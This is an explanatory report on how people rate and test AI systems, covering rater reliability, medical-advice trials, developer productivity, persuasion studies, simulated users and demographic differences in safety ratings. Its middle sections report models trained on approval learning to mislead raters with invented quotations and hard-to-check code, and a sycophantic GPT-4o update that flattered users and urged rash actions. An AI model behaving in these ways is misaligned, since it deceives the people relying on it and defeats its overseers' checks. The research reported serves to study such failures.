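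How stable a rater's answer needs to be also depends on the target. A first reaction is enough for judging a joke, but an opinion that reverses when someone rewords the question is much less useful for setting a policy on what a chatbot may tell a suicidal teenager.

### Consistent raters who answer different questions

Raters can pass every consistency test and still mislead an evaluator who assumes they all understood the question the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died after eating grapes and asks what happened. One answer explains kidney failure, and the other mostly offers comfort. Two raters might agree about which is more informative and which is kinder, yet always disagree about which is more helpful.

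A question has measurement invariance when it means the same thing to all the groups who answer it. Without this, an average mixes measurements of different constructs, and a gap between two groups' scores may come from how each group understands a word. Repeating the question won't reveal the problem. Researchers can interview raters about how they understood the question, or use differential item functioning analysis. This checks whether people from different groups who appear similar on the construct as a whole still answer one particular question differently.

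It isn't always clear whether raters disagree because they read the question differently or because they have different values. Someone who calls the comforting answer more helpful may believe that a grieving person needs comfort, which is a view about how a chatbot should behave. To remove the ambiguity while still recording differences in values, the evaluator can ask separately which answer is more informative, which is more comforting and which the rater would rather receive.

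### Impressions that follow the description

Raters can also hold definite opinions that are wrong, and a company's description of its model can contribute to them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people in the United States one of six models each, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw an accurate page. The rest saw a page for a stronger or weaker model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

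The participants rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after using it to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny phrases from sets of initials. Before the tasks, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people whose model had been undersold rated it at 4.79. The tasks narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The false descriptions hadn't changed the models, so at least one group was still wrong about them.

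The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no clear effect. But the quality of a person's work didn't predict how that person's opinion of the model changed. The table gives standardised coefficients, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness | Change in rated intelligence |
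|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in the person's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. A person who has just reported that a model fell short of expectations will naturally think less of it, so those two measures overlap, although Morabito and colleagues argue that they are distinct. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such a noisy measure is unlikely to predict anything well. The tasks also came in a fixed order, and the researchers didn't adjust for the number of statistical tests they ran. The effect of the description on people's initial opinions is better supported, because people were randomly assigned to the pages they saw.

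Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, but it fits Arena poorly because visitors there vote before they see the models' names. The two remedies the researchers recommend are to hide names and to measure people's expectations and adjust for them. Hiding names works only if voters can't recognise a model from its answers. People rating answers inside a product such as ChatGPT know whose product it is, so their ratings lack this protection.

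### Mistakes that sound right

The tone of an answer can also mislead raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Authors found a factual error |
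|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers flagged the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many evidently didn't do so thoroughly. The authors' percentages are based on only about sixty answers for each tone, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But even for ordinary answers, the crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the authors did.

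Hosking and colleagues also asked other crowdworkers for an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did. In another check, they showed raters answers that the model had written for different prompts. Raters marked these answers down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although they were no less accurate. The raters seem to have formed a general impression of each answer and let it influence their ratings on specific questions.

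If raters reward answers that sound right, training on their ratings might teach a model to sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. During training, an automatic stand-in for human approval scored the model's answers. Such a stand-in is called a reward model when it has learned from people's ratings. After training, people approved of more of the model's answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct.

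Raters had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The share of wrong story answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% after training with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective quotations. It also wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few simple tests the raters tried. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become lazier.

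Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human raters.

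In a reply printed in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer either. Raters do lack that time in many tasks, but the original paper called its training standard practice without mentioning how little of each story the model received. The human results still show that people accept many wrong answers from a model whose training rewarded plausibility, though not how often normal training produces such a model.

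### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-documented example of a related problem. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

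OpenAI then relied on users' approval again when it tested the update before launch. Such a test is poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to win approval at the user's expense. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements separating the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. It has promised that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when users' ratings look good.

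In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI observed that one default personality can't suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. That is a reasonable point about taste, but a user's approval of an answer that encourages a rash decision is poor evidence that the decision is wise.

### Why better models are harder to check

As models improve, their remaining mistakes tend to be the ones people find hardest to see. Suppose an older model gets 30 answers in 100 wrong, and raters accept only 20% of the wrong answers because most of the errors are obvious. A newer model gets only 10 in 100 wrong, but the errors are so subtle that raters accept 90% of the wrong answers. Raters also accept 90% of each model's correct answers.

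| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 63 | 81 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 9 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8.7% | 10% |

The newer model is much better, and raters correctly score it higher. But an answer they approve from the newer model is slightly more likely to be wrong than one they approve from the older model. If the developer trains the newer model on those ratings, its subtle mistakes will be rewarded as often as its correct answers, because raters accept 90% of both.

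Raters are already less accurate than AI on some everyday tasks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%. The correct labels came from higher-quality human raters, so careful people could still do the task. With harder material, even careful people may not be able to. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments with four games in which one AI system supervised another. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

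None of this applies in the same way when human judgement is the target, as it is with humour.

### Helping raters to check facts

Good reference material seems to help if raters still decide the verdict themselves. Jain and colleagues first divided the work between people and their AI fact-checker. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave its most common verdict. They accepted the AI verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Combining the two raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone.

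They then tried ten forms of help on the difficult sentences. Showing raters the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence led them to trust it too much, including when it was wrong. Showing only search results and relevant quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. That implies about 85% accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, though different people took part in the assisted and unassisted rounds, so the help may not explain the whole gain. Once raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help lowered it.

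More time should help when raters can use it to consult a good source. In Wen and colleagues' story task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five readers who had no time limit. But extra effort on weak checks helps little. The programming raters wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs and still accepted more faulty ones. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their study can't show how much more time the raters would have needed.

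Breaking an answer into parts can make better use of that time. Jain and colleagues asked about one sentence at a time, and their fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims before searching for evidence. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' raters could find mistakes in programs more easily when the code consisted of small, clearly separated functions. But somebody still has to judge the whole answer, because a writer can quote every source accurately and still leave out the passage that contradicts the argument.

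AI-written critiques can point raters to problems they would have missed, but can also include invented problems. Two recent studies of scientific peer review found this mix. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. AI reviewers raised more significant points than the top-rated human reviewer, but their accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points below the human's 92.3%. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a pilot at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Authors and committee members thought the AI reviews were better than human reviews at finding technical errors, but more likely to contain errors themselves. About half thought the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. These opinions can be mistaken in the same ways as other ratings.

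Even experts don't reliably reject bad advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI system, and the researchers planted errors in some of its assessments. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings about equally often whether the AI was wrong (21% of cases) or right (17%).

Raters may be misled less when they hear both sides than when they hear a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading AI arguments. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite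 statements, while in another condition a single copy argued for one statement, which could be true or false. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with the debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with the single adviser.

The debate's advantage is less certain than it looks from those figures. The people who read the debate started below the 50% that guessing would score, so they had more room to improve. The two groups, each with fewer than 100 people, finished only 9 points apart. Carro and colleagues found that a vote weighted by confidence did better, at 65.3%, and that discussion among the raters after the debate did not help. More than two in five people who read a debate and decided alone still chose the false statement.

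## When must people use the model instead of rating its answers?

Carro and colleagues checked whether people's own answers became more accurate after they read AI debates, rather than asking them which side had argued better. Unlike raters, who judge what the model wrote, these readers were participants, meaning people who use the model's output and whose own performance, decisions or opinions the evaluator measures.

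Some constructs are defined by effects on people. A rater can judge whether Answer A about the grapes is clear and correct, but its usefulness to a frightened dog owner depends on whether the owner then calls a vet in time. This kind of usefulness isn't a matter of human judgement, because a chatbot that doesn't improve people's decisions hasn't helped them decide, even if they all believe it has. It depends on what people do, so a rater who calls an answer useful is predicting its effect and can't confirm it by reading the text.

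| Construct | What a rater can judge | What an evaluator can measure in participants |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Whether the answer looks helpful | Whether people do a task better or faster with the model than without it |
| Persuasiveness | Whether the argument sounds convincing | Whether people change their minds or act differently |
| Dependence | Whether the answer encourages people to think for themselves | Whether people follow wrong answers, or do worse once the model is gone |

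The same person can use a model for tasks and also rate it, as participants did in Morabito and colleagues' study.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in Nature Medicine, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

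The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, took the part of the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

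| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

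Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

The table shows two separate losses. The first came during the conversation, when models often failed to mention a condition they had named when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The second loss came afterwards, when people were barely better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers.

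Adam Mahdi, whose lab ran the trial, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that people "struggle to get useful advice" from AI that has the medical knowledge. Part of the problem also lay with the models. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. That could explain the difference in advice, which Bean and colleagues treat as inconsistency. A good doctor would have asked the first participant whether the headache came on suddenly.

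The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that lists many would have an advantage. The gap is smaller for the course of action, where only one choice was allowed. The models alone averaged 56.3%, and participants in the whole trial, including the control group, averaged 43.0%. The scoring can't so easily explain why people with chatbots did worse than people without them.

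Ratings would have given a different impression. After the trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than people in the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though their own decisions were no better than the control group's. A standard benchmark would also have been misleading. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a test built from medical licensing exams. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

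### Would newer models do better?

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families on 17 medical scenarios, using patient-style messages and exam-style questions. But they had no participants, so their results can't show what people would do with the advice.

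Other work suggests that the first loss is fixable. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users discuss their real symptoms with one of five AI agents built on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis and were on average about 28% more accurate. However, the researchers scored the agent's list of possible diagnoses, not the user's decision, so the second loss could remain.

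The result also depends on who uses the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis. Their training may not explain the whole contrast with Bean and colleagues' results, because the cases also differed, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model useful to one group will be useful to another.

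### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Using a model doesn't guarantee that a person can tell how much it helped. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. They measured the effect as

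$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The last column below applies each figure to a task that would take two hours without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1 h 13 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1 h 31 min |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1 h 36 min |
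| Measured effect | +19% | 2 h 23 min |

The developers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down. The researchers examined 143 hours of screen recordings, but the measured times came from the developers' own records for each task. Both the measured times and the estimated speed-up were therefore self-reported. The time records deserve more trust, because a developer only had to note how long a task took. To estimate the speed-up, the developer had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody had observed. The trial used random assignment to provide a comparison with work done without AI.

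The slowdown was measured with older tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which the developers used from February to June 2025. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

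METR regards these figures as very weak evidence, and probably as underestimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while AI agents ran, and then struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which probably put some people off. It believes developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but can't tell how much from its experiment.

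One of METR's alternatives is to ask people. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

### Persuasion measured by what people do

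A rater can say that an argument sounds convincing without having changed their mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured opinion change directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants marked their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and marked their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants reported their own opinions instead of rating the persuader's skill, and they didn't have to estimate how much their opinions had changed.

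| Persuader | Extra agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems in the first two studies | 13.9 points |

People might report a new opinion to please the researchers, so the last of the four studies measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Donating cost participants real money, but only a small amount, and people may give away an unexpected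 bonus more easily than their savings.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, participants could give again after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. An evaluator who measured only at the end of the conversation would get a very misleading estimate of lasting influence.

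Participants' ratings of their partners were a poor measure of how those partners had behaved. How strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In the donation study, people rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about their methods, and the researchers think this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

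Someone who only read the transcripts could also miss part of the reason the AI did better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much speed mattered.

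### Dependence takes longer to measure

An evaluator can observe one form of dependence in a single session by including answers known to be wrong and recording whether people follow them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used this design with 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. The invitation didn't say that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The paper reports that the doctors became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

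Loss of skill is harder to study, because the evaluator has to test people without the model after weeks or months of use and compare them with similar people who never had it. METR's experience suggests that this second group may become hard to find. One of its developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That shows a strong preference for the tool, but the developer may still be able to work well without it.

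### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial this way, with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. They were also far too uniform, since for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

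The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. If it had matched people perfectly, human accuracy would have risen by one point for each extra point of simulated accuracy, a slope of 1. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, depending on the model, and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model.

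Similar problems appear outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helps a user. The simulated users were too cooperative and seldom frustrated or ambiguous, so the agents succeeded more often than with real people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulators were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

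The best evidence for simulating users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators that received a profile of a user's background and writing style gave AI assistants ratings that correlated at 0.7 with human ratings. That may be enough to discard weak assistants early, but it doesn't show that a simulator can imitate a participant as well as a rater. A tutor is useful if the student learns, and a language model playing a struggling student may already know the mathematics, so its conversations may not show whether a person would learn.

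### Cost, delay and risk

Studies with participants are slow. Bean and colleagues' results appeared about sixteen months after they finished collecting data, and by then companies had released several generations of models. An old result shouldn't decide whether a new model is safe to release, but the study's materials can still shorten the next one. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and data. METR has a harder problem because its participants changed as well as the models. It is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't withhold.

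The cost varies more than the objection suggests. METR paid roughly \$74,000 for about 490 hours of work in its first trial, at \$150 an hour. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total for 2,400 medical decisions, which is in the same range as paying people to rate 2,400 answers. That total excludes the doctors' and researchers' time, but a careful rating study needs experts too.

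Ethics is a firmer limit, because nobody should give a suicidal teenager a possibly harmful chatbot as an experiment. Researchers can sometimes use a safer substitute, as Bean and colleagues did with invented patients and Hackenburg and colleagues did with a charity in place of a scam. These substitutes are less realistic, since a participant playing a patient doesn't feel the patient's pain or fear.

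Close supervision is another possibility. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. A sample of 98 patients gives only limited reassurance, because even if 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98. The study also had no comparison group. For the most serious harms, evaluators may have to rely on expert ratings and records of what has already happened to users, and accept a less certain answer.

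### When a rating is enough

Ratings are enough when human judgement is the target, as with humour, or when a competent reader can check the text for a property such as a safe dose. They are also a sensible first filter, because if doctors find that a model recommends dangerous doses, that is enough to reject it without a trial with patients. Passing the filter is much weaker evidence than failing it, since the models in Bean and colleagues' trial had good medical knowledge and still didn't help participants.

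Ratings could replace a trial of usefulness if earlier trials with similar users and tasks had shown that higher-rated models leave people better off. Without that evidence, a developer who says a chatbot helps patients decide when to see a doctor has to test the claim on people making that decision.

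## How much do ratings vary with culture and background?

When human judgement is the target, two panels can give different ratings without either being wrong. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much ratings depend on the raters' country, race, age, politics and values. Since 2023 several research groups have collected ratings from large numbers of people and recorded their backgrounds. Raters disagree widely in all of these datasets, but those with similar backgrounds disagree nearly as much as those with different ones. Differences between groups are usually small on average, though they can be large on particular items.

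### Safety ratings of a chatbot's replies

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters in the United States and India rated 990 of these conversations, with 60 to 70 raters for each, compared with three to five per item in most rating projects. A further 350 conversations went to 123 raters in the United States, whom the researchers recruited to balance age and race. They removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups in this smaller set can't come from differences in what they read.

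Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" marked the reply as unsafe. The safety label therefore combines questions of fact, such as whether a theory is false, with judgements, such as whether a remark is demeaning.

An in-house expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five experts checked the labels. The panel's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert called the reply unsafe and the majority called it safe, and in 4% the reverse. These experts define the guidelines for raters, so their labels probably reflect the company's rules more than a personal reaction. The panel missed many violations if the target is whether replies follow those rules, but the expert labels are too strict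 as a measure of how a varied group of Americans sees the replies.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race seems to have affected ratings. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 16 (70%) called the reply unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters (36%). The history of lynching in the United States makes this difference easy to understand, but the numbers alone are weak evidence that race caused it. If race had no effect on ratings, a gap this large would still appear in about one in forty conversations that divided these raters as evenly as this one did. The researchers also chose this conversation from 350 as an illustration.

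### Telling group differences from chance

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, look for differences across a whole dataset. They compare how much the members of a group agree with each other and how much they agree with everyone else:

$$\text{group association} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

They measure agreement within the group with Krippendorff's alpha, then divide it by a version of alpha that only compares raters inside the group with raters outside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group shares a view of its own. At 1, members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. Below 1, they agree with outsiders more, perhaps because the group's label covers people who see things differently.

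A small group can get an extreme ratio by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and recalculate the ratio after each shuffle. If few of these ratios are as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. They apply this method to the 350 DICES conversations.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
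|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| All White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age had a significant ratio by itself, but the results for combinations of traits look quite different. White men agreed with each other unusually often, mainly because they called nearly three times as many replies safe as unsafe. White women agreed with each other less than they did with other raters. Neither pattern is visible in the figure for all White raters.

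There were only nine White men, though, and their ratio was the only one in the table that stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. Agreement was also low in every group. Even among Latine women, who agreed with each other most, alpha was only 0.24, so one Latine woman's rating predicts another's poorly.

The ratio also doesn't show which group is stricter or by how much. A multilevel model can estimate this by treating each rating as a sum:

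$$y_{ij} = \alpha + r_i + c_j + \beta g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s rating of conversation $j$, $\alpha$ is the general level of the ratings, $r_i$ is how much stricter or more lenient this rater is than others, and $c_j$ is how unsafe raters in general find this conversation. $g_i$ is 1 if the rater belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the difference in ratings associated with membership. The remainder is $\varepsilon_{ij}$.

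The rater term $r_i$ is important because one person's ratings aren't independent. If one member of a small group called all 350 conversations unsafe, a model without $r_i$ would treat this as 350 separate pieces of evidence that the group is strict, although all the ratings came from one strict person.

Homan and colleagues fitted models of this kind to all 1,340 DICES conversations, with 252 raters. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, except that raters in a catch-all racial category, which contained only seven people, were stricter. Some combinations of the two had an effect. The odds of an unsafe rating were about half as high for East Asian women as for White men, and South Asian women were more likely than White raters to choose something other than "safe". The paper is inconsistent on whether older raters were stricter or more lenient.

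The study doesn't establish how much of the variation in ratings comes from demographics. A model with only the rater and conversation terms accounted for 59% of the variation, and adding demographics raised this to only 60%. But the rater term already captured every lasting difference between people, including any associated with race or age. The paper also reports that the remaining predictors accounted for 28% of the variation. This figure is too high for demographics alone because those predictors also include the phase of data collection, and the last phase used different conversations.

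### Differences between countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared many more countries in *D3CODE*, although their raters judged social media comments rather than model output. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 35 comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", plus five obviously harmless ones to check attention. The raters also completed a 36-statement questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity.

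In six of the eight regions, people agreed with each other significantly more than with people elsewhere. The ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with people elsewhere was highest in sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31). It was about 1 in the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere (China and countries with cultural ties to it). Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation.

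These comments were more divisive than an ordinary sample would be. Half of the 4,554 came from material likely to cause disagreement, and another 40% mentioned a social group. The paper lists some that received opposite verdicts in different regions, including one in which the commenter asks whether growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters found it offensive in four regions, including the Arab countries and North America, but not in the other four, including Western Europe. Such splits are weak evidence of regional differences, because a comment might have only three raters in each region. If exactly half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the majority verdicts of three raters per region would still split four regions to four 27% of the time.

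Language may explain part of the regional differences. Every comment was in English, and all the raters said they read it well. Yet people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were the most likely to say they didn't understand a comment (6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere). People in mainly English-speaking countries probably didn't understand less, so raters elsewhere may have been less willing to admit confusion, and some may have guessed.

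Even in a dataset this large, results for very small groups can be unreliable. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed the same ratings, found a ratio of 2.17 for people who didn't identify as men or women, and concluded that evaluators should prioritise recruiting them. But there were only 41 such people, and the comments were divided into about 130 batches. If the researchers assigned people to batches at random, only about six pairs of these raters would have seen the same comments. Six pairs are too few to establish that non-binary raters share a distinctive view, though there may be other good reasons to recruit them.

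For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 models. They asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something connected with their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Some raters scored identical answers differently.

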